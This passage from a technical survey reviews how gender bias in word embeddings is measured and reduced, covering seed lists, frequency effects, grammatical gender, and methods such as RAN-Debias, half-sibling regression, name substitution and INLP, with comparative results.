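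Research on seed words, the lists that define a concept such as "female" in a bias measure, supports the same conclusion. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) gathered 178 such lists from 18 highly cited works. Some lists contain the stereotypes they should help to measure, including one for domestic work that features "mom" and "mum". The measured similarity between "female" and unpleasant words varied widely with the choice of female list in vectors trained on reviews of history books and biographies, but it was consistent across lists in vectors trained on reviews of romance novels.

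Antoniak and Mimno also measured how far apart a list's male and female words lie along the direction they define, on a scale from 0 to 1. Family words such as "sister" and "brother" scored 0.909, while a list with rare words such as "countrywoman" and "sororal" scored 0.375. These experiments concern projections and WEAT, the test that compares sets of words, so the results apply to PMN only through its labels. Using a single common pair like "he" and "she" avoids the worst of the problem.

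### Word frequency

A word's gender lean can also depend on how common the word is. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, scored each word by its average cosine with eight female words minus its average cosine with eight male words. In pretrained GloVe vectors, the most frequent 3,000 or so words leaned male on average and rarer words leaned female. In the Google News vectors, the main effect was a large male lean among the 100 most frequent words.

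Common words might really occur in more male contexts. To rule this out, the researchers took the English Wikipedia of April 2021, about 1.7 billion words, and made five versions with all the words in random order. They trained word2vec and GloVe vectors on each version and averaged the scores. Shuffling keeps each word's frequency the same but makes its neighbours on the page random. "Nurse" is then no more likely to occur near "she" than the frequencies of the two words would suggest, so a valid measure should find no bias.

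Both the GloVe and word2vec vectors showed bias anyway. The average male lean grew with word frequency and became large for words with more than about 10,000 occurrences. Rare words leaned female in GloVe and slightly male in word2vec. Valentini and colleagues suspect that the vectors encode frequency as well as meaning, and that frequent words therefore resemble the male reference words, which are more frequent than the female ones. "He" occurs 11.8 million times in their Wikipedia text and "she" 3.5 million times.

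They tested differences between cosines, not neighbour counts, so their finding applies to PMN through the male and female labels given to the neighbours. This could affect many words. About 11,800 words in their corpus occur more than 10,000 times, which is nearly a quarter of the 50,000 most frequent words that Gonen and Goldberg started with.

Frequency might influence the neighbourhoods too. Valentini and colleagues cite earlier work which found that common and rare words lie in different regions of an embedding. If a common word has mostly common neighbours, the word itself and more of its neighbours will have a male label because of their frequency. This would raise the correlation between neighbour counts and projections even without any stereotype. Running the neighbour count on shuffled text would show how large the effect is, but nobody seems to have published such a test. In real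 text, meaning also affects the vectors, so the effect of frequency is probably smaller than in shuffled text.

As a comparison, the researchers scored the same words without any vectors, by counting how often each word $x$ occurs near the female words $A$ and the male words $B$:

$$\text{Bias}_{\text{PMI}}(x) = \log \frac{P(x \mid A)}{P(x \mid B)}$$

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is a standard measure of how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. The PMI score skewed slightly male but showed no clear dependence on word frequency in either the real or the shuffled text.

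The score is also easier to interpret. In *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts* (Valentini, Rosati and colleagues, 2021), "nurse" scores 1.316 in Wikipedia, meaning it is 3.7 times as likely to occur near the female words as near the male ones. Across occupations, the score's correlation with the share of women in each job was 0.69, compared with 0.71 for word2vec and GloVe. The score would be a promising source of labels for PMN because the labels would come from the text instead of the vectors under test. However, many rare words hardly ever occur near "she" or "he", so their labels would be noisy.

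### RIPA and the case for removing the gender direction

Ethayarajh and colleagues agree that the usual measures are flawed, but their theorem about training on an unbiased corpus defends the method that Gonen and Goldberg attack. Their own measure, the relational inner product association (RIPA), is the projection

$$\text{RIPA}(w) = w \cdot b$$

where $b$ is a gender direction of length 1 and $w$ keeps its original length. Cosine measures divide by the lengths of all the vectors involved, including those for "man" and "woman". Ethayarajh and colleagues object that a vector's length contains useful information and depends on how frequent the word is. If "man" and "woman" have different frequencies, dividing by their lengths can make a neutral word look biased.

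When word2vec vectors fit their training data perfectly and RIPA uses a single gender pair, RIPA is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of a word's probability near "man" to its probability near "woman". Researchers can therefore compare a word's gender lean in the vectors with its lean in the text, as Ethayarajh and colleagues did for Wikipedia. For 200 randomly chosen words, the average lean was 0.125 in the text and 0.119 in the vectors, so training did not increase the lean on average. For 68 stereotyped words, the average rose from 0.253 in the text to 0.450 in the vectors. For "nurse", the lean went from −0.190 to −1.047, where negative means female.

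Their explanation is that training also draws words together when they merely share many contexts. "Nurse" moves closer to "woman" than their direct co-occurrence would justify, because both occur near the same other words. The same process gives "nurse" its neighbours, so stereotypes reach the vectors through shared contexts as well as through "he" and "she", which lends Gonen and Goldberg some support.

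RIPA can't replace the neighbour count as a test of what debiasing leaves behind, because a word's RIPA is zero by definition once a method has removed $b$ from the word's vector. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* uses RIPA for direct bias but not for indirect bias, partly because RIPA needs words in pairs and the choice of pairing can change the scores. RIPA's robustness is also in doubt. Ethayarajh and colleagues expected that using "king" and "queen" instead of "man" and "woman" would make a negligible difference, but Zhang and colleagues found that this switch reversed the direction of bias for 91 of the 320 professions.

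The theorem still gives a fair reason to question whether the neighbour count measures bias. In a text where "nurse" and "receptionist" each occur equally often near "man" and "woman", the two jobs could remain neighbours because both also occur near words like "uniform", "shift" and "appointment". By Ethayarajh and colleagues' definition, neither job would then be biased with respect to "man" and "woman". Gonen and Goldberg would answer that both jobs still have as neighbours other jobs that people associate with women, and that a program can learn from this. Both statements can be true of the same vectors, so more measurements of either kind won't settle the disagreement, which is about what to call bias.

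Ethayarajh and colleagues also blame part of Hard Debias's poor record on its word list, which treats "wolf cub" as inherently gendered but omits "godfather". Debiasing should preserve appropriate gender analogies and remove stereotyped ones, but among strongly gendered analogies, debiasing with this list preserved 16.5% of the appropriate ones and 80.0% of the stereotyped ones. When the researchers selected words automatically, it preserved 94.9% and 36.7%. Their method compared each word's projection on a definitional gender direction with its projection on a stereotype direction built from pairs like "doctor" and "midwife". A better word list makes removing a direction more accurate, but it doesn't change the similarities between neutral words.

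Doubts about cosine measures also apply to PMN, which uses cosines to find the neighbours and usually to label them. Valentini, Rosati and their co-authors argue that a difference between cosines has no clear meaning and does not separate words that occur together from words that only share contexts. Schröder and colleagues defend cosines on practical grounds. Some programs, such as those that group similar documents, use cosine similarity directly, so biased cosines bias their results. Tests on a finished application also do not separate the bias of the vectors from any bias the application adds.

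### Grammatical gender and other genders

In Italian and German, every noun has a grammatical gender, and articles and adjectives change to match it. In Italian, "a long journey" is "un lungo viaggio", but "a long trip" is "una lunga gita", because "viaggio" is masculine and "gita" is feminine. The two nouns therefore appear near different word forms, and a program that learns from contexts will place their vectors farther apart.

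Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg (2019), in *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?*, found that most of the ten nearest neighbours of "gita" are feminine. "Viaggio" is not among them, although in English "journey" is among the ten nearest neighbours of "trip". They then compared 529 pairs of inanimate nouns, using the pairs' English translations as a reference.

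| Language | Average cosine, same gender | Average cosine, different gender | Gap | Gap in the English translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.442 | 0.385 | 0.057 | 0.009 |
| German | 0.491 | 0.415 | 0.076 | 0.043 |

More than half of the German gap also appears in English, so those same-gender pairs happen to be closer in meaning. The Italian gap is almost entirely due to grammar. Modest differences in cosine can move a word a long way down a neighbour list. For the Italian pairs that people had rated most alike, the average rank of one noun in the other's list was 4,884 if the genders matched and 12,947 if they didn't, even though the pairs with different genders were closer in English.

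All this would count as bias under PMN. On the Italian direction from "lei" (she) to "lui" (he), "zuppa" (soup) has a projection of −0.079, not far from the −0.10 of "nurse" in English. Feminine nouns would have mostly "female" neighbours even in a text free of stereotypes. Hard Debias set the projections of the inanimate nouns to zero but reduced the Italian gap in similarity only from 0.057 to 0.049, the same pattern that Gonen and Goldberg found for stereotypes in English. Changing the training text worked better. Replacing the surrounding words with their dictionary forms, or putting them all in one gender, removed most of the effect and improved the vectors.

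Veeman and Basirat (2020), in *An exploration of the encoding of grammatical gender in word embeddings*, trained a classifier to read the gender of nouns from Swedish, Danish and Dutch vectors. The classifier became much less accurate when they removed features such as articles from the training text. These languages mostly divide nouns into common and neuter gender, not masculine and feminine, so words can form grammatical groups without reference to men and women. *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* (2020) compares the effects of grammatical gender and topical gender bias and finds the grammatical effect larger.

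Job titles need separate treatment in such languages because many have a masculine and a feminine form. In *Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Hindi and Marathi*, Kirtane and Anand (2022) split their list of 166 professions into neutral and gendered titles. For the gendered titles, they checked whether the masculine form relates to male words in the same way as the feminine form does to female words. A neighbour count could also compare the two forms of each title. Marathi also has a neuter gender, for which PMN has no label.

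PMN also has no label for people who are neither men nor women. It labels "nonbinary" male or female according to the sign of the word's projection, so such words would count as male or female neighbours. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* describes how Manzini and colleagues extended the gender direction by using sets of three or more words instead of pairs. A neighbour count could likewise report a separate share for each group. Its reference words would need to be frequent enough to have reliable vectors, and they may be too rare in older news text.

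## Debiasing methods that also move the neighbours

Neither Hard Debias nor GN-GloVe does much to separate stereotyped neighbours such as "nurse" and "receptionist". After the 2019 critique, several research groups built methods meant to change the neighbourhoods too, some by moving the vectors of an existing embedding and others by editing the text before training. Most improve on Hard Debias in at least one test. But wherever researchers have repeated Gonen and Goldberg's neighbour count, a word's original bias still predicts its neighbours fairly well.

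### Pushing biased neighbours away

Kumar and colleagues introduced RAN-Debias in 2020. RAN stands for repulsion, attraction and neutralization. The method takes an existing embedding, a gender direction and a list of words to debias. To make the list, the program looks up each word in WordNet and the Oxford dictionary, and treats it as inherently gendered only if both definitions contain a term like "man" or "girl". It leaves inherently gendered words, names and very common words such as "the" unchanged. In a Wikipedia GloVe embedding of 322,636 words, this leaves 274,724 to debias. On a test list of 704 words, the procedure sorted 85.9% correctly, compared with 78.8% for the classifier in Hard Debias.

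For each word on the list, with original vector $w$, the program searches for a new vector $w'$ that minimizes

$$F = \tfrac{1}{8}F_r + \tfrac{6}{8}F_a + \tfrac{1}{8}F_n$$

where

$$F_r = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{n \in S} |\cos(w',n)|, \qquad F_a = \frac{1-\cos(w',w)}{2}, \qquad F_n = |\cos(w',g)|$$

The repulsion term $F_r$ pushes the word away from the set $S$, which contains those of the word's 100 nearest original neighbours whose indirect bias $\beta$ with it exceeds 0.05. A $\beta$ above 0.05 means that removing the gender direction would reduce the pair's similarity by more than 5%. The attraction term $F_a$ keeps the word near its old position, and the neutralization term $F_n$ reduces its component along the gender direction $g$. Kumar and colleagues chose the weights by trying values on the same kinds of test that they report.

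The weights look as if attraction counts six times as much as repulsion, but the 2 in the denominator of $F_a$ halves that to three. If one sets the neutralization term aside, and the cosines with the repelled neighbours stay positive, the best new vector has a simple form:

$$w' \propto 3w - \bar n$$

where $\bar n$ is the average of the repelled neighbours' vectors. Suppose "nurse" has one repelled neighbour, at a cosine of 0.60. The new vector for "nurse" has a cosine of only 0.32 with that neighbour's old vector, and of 0.95 with its own. If there are many repelled neighbours, with cosines of about 0.50 to one another, the average similarity drops only from 0.60 to about 0.54. Neighbours that are on the list themselves also move, which can separate the words further. Hard Debias, by comparison, lowers a cosine of 0.60 only to 0.56 even for two words that both have a gender component of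 0.30.

Without repulsion, the method is equivalent to Hard Debias for nearly all neutral words. The same algebra shows that, with only attraction and neutralization, any word with a gender component below one third moves to the nearest vector whose gender component is exactly zero, as it does in the neutralize step of Hard Debias.

### What the GIPE scores measure

Kumar and colleagues scored the result with GIPE, their weighted average of how many of a word's 100 nearest neighbours have a $\beta$ above a threshold (lower is better). They also tested a method by Kaneko and Bollegala, here called GP-GloVe, which re-encodes the vectors with a neural network and is meant to keep the gender of words like "beard".

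| Embedding | GIPE at threshold 0.03 | At 0.05 | At 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.115 | 0.038 | 0.015 |
| Hard Debias | 0.069 | 0.015 | 0.004 |
| GP-GloVe | 0.145 | 0.048 | 0.018 |
| GN-GloVe | 0.142 | 0.052 | 0.022 |
| RAN-Debias | 0.040 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| RAN-Debias without repulsion | 0.069 | 0.015 | 0.004 |
| RAN-Debias without neutralization | 0.060 | 0.014 | 0.007 |

Without repulsion, the scores match those of Hard Debias to three decimals, as expected from the algebra. At a threshold of 0.03, neutralization alone accounts for 0.046 of the 0.075 total reduction.

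Hard Debias lowers GIPE by 40%. This is consistent with Gonen and Goldberg's critique, because GIPE measures the part of the problem that Hard Debias can fix. Every pair with a $\beta$ above 0.03 loses more than 3% of its cosine under Hard Debias, and some of these pairs drop out of the top 100. On the same GloVe vectors, *A Causal Inference Method for Reducing Gender Bias in Word Embedding Relations* (Yang and Feng, 2019) found that Hard Debias lowered the correlation between male-neighbour counts and original bias only from 0.773 to 0.688.

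The two measures give conflicting results for GN-GloVe. Its GIPE is 23% higher than that of ordinary GloVe, but its neighbour correlation is slightly lower, at 0.734. Part of the rise in GIPE may be an artefact. $\beta$ is a share of the original similarity, so it is larger for pairs that were further apart. Two words with gender components of 0.15 have a $\beta$ of 1.5% at a cosine of 0.60 and 3.5% at 0.40. Retraining changes the neighbour lists and brings in words that used to be further away, and some of these will cross the threshold even if gender did not cause the change. Kumar and colleagues also used the published GN-GloVe vectors, which include the coordinate where the method stores gender, and this can bring words with the same gender lean closer together.

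RAN-Debias pushes away original neighbours with a $\beta$ above 0.05, and GIPE counts neighbours with a high $\beta$, so the method's low GIPE is weaker evidence than it looks. A low score is still not guaranteed, because the words that replace those neighbours could also have a high $\beta$. But neither the method nor GIPE accounts for stereotyped associations outside the gender direction, which were the main subject of the 2019 critique. When Kumar and colleagues computed GIPE over the words that Hard Debias treats as neutral, RAN-Debias did better at the two lower thresholds but worse at 0.07, where its GIPE was 0.011 against 0.007.

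Kumar and colleagues also list how far individual neighbours moved. In GloVe, "housekeeper" is the 29th-nearest neighbour of "nurse". It is 54th after Hard Debias, 28th in GN-GloVe and 152nd after RAN-Debias, while "midwife" stays second. This is the kind of change Gonen and Goldberg wanted to see. But "housekeeper" is the only neutral word among the sixteen unwanted neighbours listed. The other fifteen are names or words like "mother", "son" and "actress", which the 2019 neighbour count excludes. They did not report that count or the clustering test for RAN-Debias.

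### Removing a second component

Wang and colleagues suspected that word frequency distorts the gender direction and so makes Hard Debias less effective. To test this, they trained GloVe on a corpus of a billion words, then duplicated the sentences containing "boy" and trained it again. The difference vector between "boy" and "girl" changed in length by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for "man" and "woman", and its angles to the other gender difference vectors also changed. This shows that frequency affects a single pair, but the effect on the gender direction should be smaller because that direction combines ten pairs.

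Their method, Double-Hard Debias, removes one extra component before applying Hard Debias. It relies on Mu and Viswanath's finding that an embedding's top principal components, the directions in which it varies most, largely encode word frequency. The program subtracts the average vector and computes the principal components. For each one, it deletes that component alone, applies Hard Debias, and clusters the 500 most male and 500 most female words. It then removes the component whose deletion gave the lowest clustering accuracy, which was the second for GloVe and the eighth for word2vec.

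The table gives the clustering accuracy in per cent for different numbers of words of each gender.

| Embedding and method | 100 words | 500 words | 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, Hard Debias | 59.0 | 62.1 | 68.1 |
| GloVe, Double-Hard Debias | 51.5 | 55.5 | 59.5 |
| word2vec, Hard Debias | 79.5 | 74.3 | 79.8 |
| word2vec, Double-Hard Debias | 71.0 | 52.3 | 56.7 |

These are the lowest clustering figures of any method here, but the program chose which component to remove by its score on this same test, using the same words. The improvement extends to the larger set, half of which played no part in the choice, so it isn't limited to the words used for selection. Still, the result shows only that removing a suitably chosen component can break up the two clusters. As with Du and Joseph's method, a classifier might still recover most of the words' original lean.

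The selection rule doesn't refer to frequency, and Wang and colleagues do not show that the chosen components encode it. They also compute the candidate components from the whole vocabulary in their pseudocode, but from the 1,000 biased words in their text. If only the biased words are used, a leading component could simply be the main difference between the male and female groups.

The WEAT results suggest that little else changed. In GloVe, the effect size for the association of names with career and family words was 1.55 after Hard Debias and 1.53 after Double-Hard Debias. In word2vec, it was 1.80 and 1.73. A method that had removed most of the gender information outside the gender direction should have lowered these figures further.

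### Subtracting what gendered words predict

Yang and Feng treat debiasing as a causal inference problem. They assume that the vectors for "mother" and "nurse" share one hidden source, gender, and that their other meanings come from separate sources. Any part of the "nurse" vector that inherently gendered words can predict should then be gender information, so subtracting the prediction should leave the legitimate meaning. The technique is called half-sibling regression because the vectors share one parent. Other researchers had proposed it for removing noise from measurements.

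The inputs are an embedding and a list of 223 male and 223 female words. With the gendered vectors as the columns of a matrix $V_D$ and the remaining vectors as the columns of $V_N$, the debiased vectors are

$$\hat V_N = V_N - V_D\,(V_D^T V_D + \alpha I)^{-1} V_D^T V_N$$

This is ridge regression, in which the constant $\alpha$ limits how much the prediction can explain. Yang and Feng set $\alpha$ to 60. Without it, the prediction would be perfect and nothing would be left, because 446 words can span all 300 dimensions of the embedding.

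A standard result about ridge regression shows what the method does to each vector. Along each principal direction of the gendered words, it keeps the fraction

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sigma^2+\alpha}$$

of a neutral word's component, where $\sigma^2$ is the sum of the squared components of all the gendered words along that direction. If $\sigma^2$ is 60, for example, the component is halved. The method therefore shrinks many directions instead of deleting one, and shrinks those most where gendered words have large components. These include directions that separate men from women, but also any that reflect what the gendered words have in common, such as family, royalty and weddings.

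Ding and colleagues criticize this feature because "bride" and "bridegroom" both contain information about weddings, so predicting "cake" from them would remove some of its legitimate meaning. They instead use differences such as "he" minus "she", in which the shared meaning mostly cancels. For each of the 50,000 most frequent words, their method first removes the part of the vector that lies along eleven such differences. It then adds back a prediction of the vector, made from other words and adjusted to exclude unwanted gender effects. One version, P-DeSIP, adjusts for pairs like "bride" and "bridegroom", which carry gender along with other meanings. The other, U-DeSIP, builds its prediction from adjectives and nouns that the researchers accept as legitimately linked with gender.

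Both papers ran the 2019 tests on the same Wikipedia GloVe vectors.

| Embedding | Clustering accuracy | Neighbour correlation, vocabulary | Neighbour correlation, professions | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 100% | 0.773 | 0.820 | 99.8% |
| Hard Debias | 80.5% | 0.688 | 0.716 | 90.7% |
| GP-GloVe | 100% | 0.770 | 0.810 | 99.8% |
| GN-GloVe | 85.6% | 0.734 | 0.793 | 98.2% |
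| Half-sibling regression | 94.1% | 0.642 | 0.680 | 90.6% |
| P-DeSIP | 79.1% | 0.643 | 0.710 | 85.5% |
| U-DeSIP | 79.2% | 0.642 | 0.706 | 85.5% |

The figures for the first five embeddings are identical in the two papers, so they aren't two independent confirmations. The 80.5% for Hard Debias is close to Aekula and colleagues' 80.2% but far from Wang and colleagues' 62.1%. Because of this gap, one can't rank Double-Hard Debias's 55.5% against the other clustering figures here.

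The newer methods improve modestly on Hard Debias. P-DeSIP's lead in clustering is 14 words out of 1,000. The lowest correlation for the whole vocabulary is 0.642, so original bias still accounts for 41% of the variation in male-neighbour counts, down from 60% in GloVe and 47% after Hard Debias.

Half-sibling regression has the lowest correlation for professions but does worse than Hard Debias on clustering accuracy. One reason may be that it leaves much of the gender direction in place. It reduced the average projection on "he" minus "she" only from 0.0375 to 0.0218, while Hard Debias reduced it to 0.0007. The remaining projection can be enough for a clustering program to separate the most extreme words.

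The individual counts show a larger change than the correlation does. In the original GloVe vectors, "nanny" has fewer than 10 male neighbours out of 100, and "warden" has about 90. After half-sibling regression, both have about 60. In Yang and Feng's plot of selected professions, the male shares mostly move closer to 50%. This kind of compression has little effect on the correlation, so the method evens out neighbourhoods more than the drop from 0.820 to 0.680 suggests, although two words and a plot of selected professions are limited evidence.

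### Swapping words and names in the training text

Counterfactual data augmentation changes the training text instead of the vectors. In the version that Lu and colleagues proposed in 2018, a program copies the corpus and swaps the words of 124 gendered pairs in the copy, so that "the woman cleaned the kitchen" becomes "the man cleaned the kitchen". The embedding is then trained as usual on both versions together. A refinement leaves gendered words unchanged if they refer to a named person, so that a queen called Elizabeth does not become a king.

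*It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019), which shares an author with the critique, points out that this exception can reinforce stereotypes. If "he" refers to Tom, a successful and powerful executive, the copy leaves the sentence unchanged, and the corpus now contains the stereotype twice. Doubling the text also makes its statistics unnatural, since almost every word occurs an even number of times.

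They made two changes. First, in counterfactual data substitution, the program swaps the gendered words in about half of the documents, chosen at random, without adding copies of the documents. Second, it also swaps first names. The researchers took the 2,500 most frequent names of each gender from US Social Security records and paired names that are similar in frequency and in how strongly they are associated with one gender. Pairing "John" with "Taylor", which both men and women use, would often fail to change the gender. Name-recognition software keeps the program from swapping "rose" when it means the flower or "mark" when it is a verb.

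The researchers trained word2vec on Gigaword, a large newspaper corpus, and on Wikipedia. They then compressed the vectors of the 1,000 most biased words to two dimensions and clustered them. They report the V-measure instead of accuracy. It is 0 if the clusters are unrelated to gender and 1 if they match it perfectly. Substitution with names reduced the V-measure by 58% on Gigaword, to 0.420, and by 39% on Wikipedia, to 0.609. Hard Debias reduced it by only 11% and 1%, even when given the same pairs of names.

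The V-measure makes the improvement look larger than accuracy would. With two clusters of equal size and evenly spread mistakes, it equals

$$V = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the share of words in the wrong cluster. A V-measure of 0.420 then corresponds to an accuracy of about 86%, and 0.609 to about 92%. On Gigaword, the Hard Debias variant with names would be at about 98.5%. So swapping names put many more words in the wrong cluster than Hard Debias did in the same test, but the large majority of stereotyped words still grouped by gender. A classifier could recover the original lean of 88.9% of unseen words on Wikipedia. Hall Maudslay and colleagues accordingly call their method a partial solution.

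The associations of names were also hard to remove. On Gigaword, the WEAT effect size for career and family fell only from 1.74 to 1.45 after substitution with names. The mathematics and science tests, which use words like "brother" and "sister", no longer showed significant associations.

A more radical edit removes gender from the training text. Hargrave, in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Word Embeddings using Explicit Gender Free Corpus*, merged 77 gendered pairs into single tokens, so that "he" and "she" became the same word, and replaced 7,082 first names with one neutral token. After training GloVe on Wikipedia text, Hargrave restored the individual words by giving each vector an extra coordinate, positive for male words and negative for female ones. Direct bias is then zero by construction, but in tests the method generally reduced indirect bias less than earlier methods did.

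Hargrave's result helps explain where the neighbourhoods come from. The program was never trained on "nurse" next to "she" or a common woman's name, so stereotyped words must have stayed together mostly because of other words in their contexts. Swapping has the same limitation because it doesn't change the other words around "nurse" and "receptionist". Hall Maudslay and colleagues add that a debiasing method shouldn't break every such link, because words like "engineer" and "car" may both be associated with men but are also related for reasons unconnected with gender.

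### The cost to similarity and analogy scores

Moving neighbours could damage the vectors, so researchers usually repeat the standard benchmarks. One of the most common is SimLex-999, which compares cosines with people's ratings of how similar 999 pairs of words are. The table gives the correlation between the two.

| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| RAN-Debias, GloVe | 0.349 | 0.344 |
| Half-sibling regression, GloVe | 0.347 | 0.397 |
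| P-DeSIP, GloVe | 0.347 | 0.377 |
| Substitution with names, Gigaword | 0.385 | 0.380 |
| Substitution with names, Wikipedia | 0.368 | 0.362 |

None of these methods lowers the score by more than 0.006, and half-sibling regression and P-DeSIP raise it. Yang and Feng also found better results on most of their other similarity tests. These gains may not come from removing gender bias. Mu and Viswanath had already shown that deleting an embedding's strongest directions improves such benchmarks, and half-sibling regression may shrink some of the same directions.

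Analogy scores change little too. On the Google analogy test, Wang and colleagues report 70.8% for GloVe and 70.4% after Double-Hard Debias. But in a test that sorts words into categories such as foods and animals, the score on one of four datasets fell from 51.2% to 46.7%. Kumar and colleagues report that RAN-Debias raised the score on grammatical analogies from 52.3% to 62.9%, and credit the rise to better neighbourhoods. That explanation is doubtful, because Hard Debias reached 62.8% in their test. Wang and colleagues also measured 62.8% for the same GloVe vectors without debiasing, so the 52.3% starting figure is probably too low.

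General benchmarks contain few gendered words, so they can miss damage to how the vectors represent gender. Hall Maudslay and colleagues therefore used 506 family analogies that should survive debiasing, such as "boy" is to "girl" as "nephew" is to "niece". On Gigaword, even the best version of Hard Debias raised the error rate from 9.3% to 27.1%, while swapping words in the text lowered it. Half-sibling regression can also damage gender information, because it treats any gendered word missing from its word list as neutral and subtracts the gender. On 40 questions with gendered pairs missing from the list, it picked the right pair 10% of the time, compared with 57.5% for GloVe and 97.5% for P-DeSIP. These percentages are very rough because the questions use only two gendered pairs.

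Text-based methods are also harder to apply because they need the original corpus and a full round of training, whereas RAN-Debias and half-sibling regression work on published vectors.

### Comparisons on the same vectors

*Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* compares Hard Debias, Double-Hard Debias and RAN-Debias on word2vec vectors trained on one small corpus. It uses 91 stereotyped professions and averages the clustering accuracy over 15 runs.

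| Method | Clustering accuracy | Right answers on gender analogies | Stereotyped answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original word2vec | 58.0% | 72.3% | 17.5% |
| Hard Debias | 58.3% | 73.3% | 8.0% |
| Double-Hard Debias | 57.1% | 32.3% | 25.0% |
| RAN-Debias | 55.4% | 88.8% | 4.3% |
| Names masked, gender taught explicitly | 51.6% | 74.0% | 12.5% |

The clustering results are no basis for ranking the established methods. The original vectors score 58.0%, and even a random split of 91 words would average about 54%, because the score uses whichever labelling of the two clusters fits better. The differences between the first four rows are also no larger than the variation between runs. The poor analogy results for Double-Hard Debias are more informative, as they suggest that removing an extra component can damage legitimate gender relations, at least in vectors from a small corpus.

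The paper's proposed method, in the last row, replaces common first names with a single token and trains the vectors to predict whether each word is male, female or neutral. The paper concludes that names are the main carriers of bias, but its figures give little support for this, since masking names without the extra training left clustering accuracy at 58.4%.

In *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings after SCM-based intersectional bias*, Kocadag, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) tested three ways of removing a component from word2vec, GloVe and ConceptNet Numberbatch embeddings. They worked with combinations of gender and race, and removed directions for warmth and competence, two dimensions psychologists use to describe stereotypes. Partial projection, the mildest method, kept neighbourhoods stable, while stronger projections sometimes improved analogies while making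 neighbourhoods less stable. The study measured how useful the vectors remained, not whether words still clustered by gender. Kresin and colleagues (2026) varied the number of deleted components, but did not include any of the methods that push neighbours apart or edit the text.

The Fair Embedding Engine library, by Kumar and colleagues, could support part of a fuller comparison because it offers several debiasing methods and bias measures through one interface, though its PMN function would need labels from the original embedding. RAN-Debias and name swapping appear to have no published neighbour correlation to compare with the 0.642 for half-sibling regression.

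## Erasing gender so that a classifier cannot recover it

Gonen and Goldberg showed that, after debiasing, a classifier could still predict whether most words had originally leaned male or female. A second group of methods, called concept erasure, tries to make that prediction fail. The problem has an exact solution for linear classifiers, which separate two groups with a straight line or its flat equivalent in more dimensions. Nonlinear classifiers can usually still recover the gender after erasure, and words' neighbourhoods change much less than linear classifiers' accuracy does.

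### Adversarial training

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, trained two models against each other. The predictor solves word analogies. The adversary receives the predictor's answer and estimates how far the correct answer lies along the gender direction. If $L_P$ and $L_A$ are the errors of the two models, training moves the predictor's weights $W$ against

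$$\nabla_W L_P - \text{proj}_{\nabla_W L_A} \nabla_W L_P - \alpha \nabla_W L_A$$

where $\nabla_W L$ is the change in weights that would increase an error fastest. The first term improves the analogies. The second removes the part of that improvement that would also affect the adversary, and the third makes the adversary's estimates worse, with $\alpha$ setting how strongly.

In the experiment on words, the predictor had little freedom. For "man is to woman as he is to ...", it computed the usual $v = \text{woman} + \text{he} - \text{man}$ and returned

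$$\hat y = v - w\,(w \cdot v)$$

with only the vector $w$ to learn. Training with the adversary gave $w$ a length of 0.96 and a dot product of 0.55 with the gender direction $g$. A $w$ of length 1 would delete exactly one direction, so the result resembles the neutralize step of Hard Debias, except that the deleted direction is about 55° away from $g$. A vector pointing exactly along $g$ would keep 70% of its gender component.

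Gonen and Goldberg guessed, without testing it, that this method would do no better than Hard Debias. They are probably right about this version, which also removes only one direction. The published example is consistent with their guess. Debiasing replaced "nanny" and "maid" with "obstetrician" and "surgeon" among the answers to "he is to she as doctor is to ...", but "nurse" stayed in first place. Zhang and colleagues explain that "nurse" is the nearest neighbour of "doctor" in these vectors and that no amount of debiasing will change this.

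Kenna's version retrains the vectors themselves, which allows much larger changes and may explain why the neighbour correlation fell so far on *Metamorphosis*. Every ten passes through the text, Kenna recalculated the projections that the adversary was trained to predict. Besides using a tiny corpus, the comparison doesn't control for the amount of training. The original vectors were trained for 750 passes, and the debiased ones for a further 750 with the adversary. Kenna reports no vectors trained for 1,500 ordinary passes, so longer training could account for part of the drop.

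Adversarial training is also unreliable. Zhang and colleagues call it "hard to get right and often touchy", because badly chosen settings quickly make it diverge.

### Iterative nullspace projection

In a paper that Gonen and Goldberg co-wrote, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, replaced the contest between two models with a simpler loop, iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

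1. Label words as male, female or neutral by their original projection on "he" minus "she".
2. Train a linear classifier to predict the labels. With two labels, it scores a word $x$ by $w \cdot x$, where $w$ is a vector of learned weights.
3. Delete the component of every word along $w$:

$$x \leftarrow x - \frac{w \cdot x}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

4. Train a new classifier on the changed vectors, delete its direction too, and repeat until a new classifier does no better than guessing the most common label.

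After step 3, $w \cdot x$ is zero for every word, so the old classifier can no longer tell the words apart. The vectors that a classifier scores as zero form its nullspace, hence the name.

Hard Debias deletes the gender direction. INLP uses that direction only to label words, then deletes whatever directions predict the labels. After ten rounds of INLP, a linear classifier could tell male from female words with 54.4% accuracy, compared with 80.7% after deleting ten hand-picked directions, such as "woman" minus "man" and "daughter" minus "son".

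For the full test, Ravfogel and colleagues took the 150,000 most common words in GloVe and ran 35 rounds, using 7,500 words for each label.

| Test | Before | After 35 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a linear classifier | 100% | 49.3% |
| Accuracy of a neural network with one hidden layer | not reported | 85.0% |
| V-measure of two clusters | 100% | 0.31% |
| Correlation of neighbour bias with original bias, professions | 0.852 | 0.734 |

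A V-measure of 0.31% corresponds to a clustering accuracy of about 53% if the mistakes are evenly spread. Names were also no longer significantly associated with career, mathematics and science words (p-values between 0.302 and 0.855). On these tests INLP does far better than Hard Debias. But the neighbour correlation hardly improved, and original bias still accounts for 54% of the variation in neighbour counts among professions, down from 73%.

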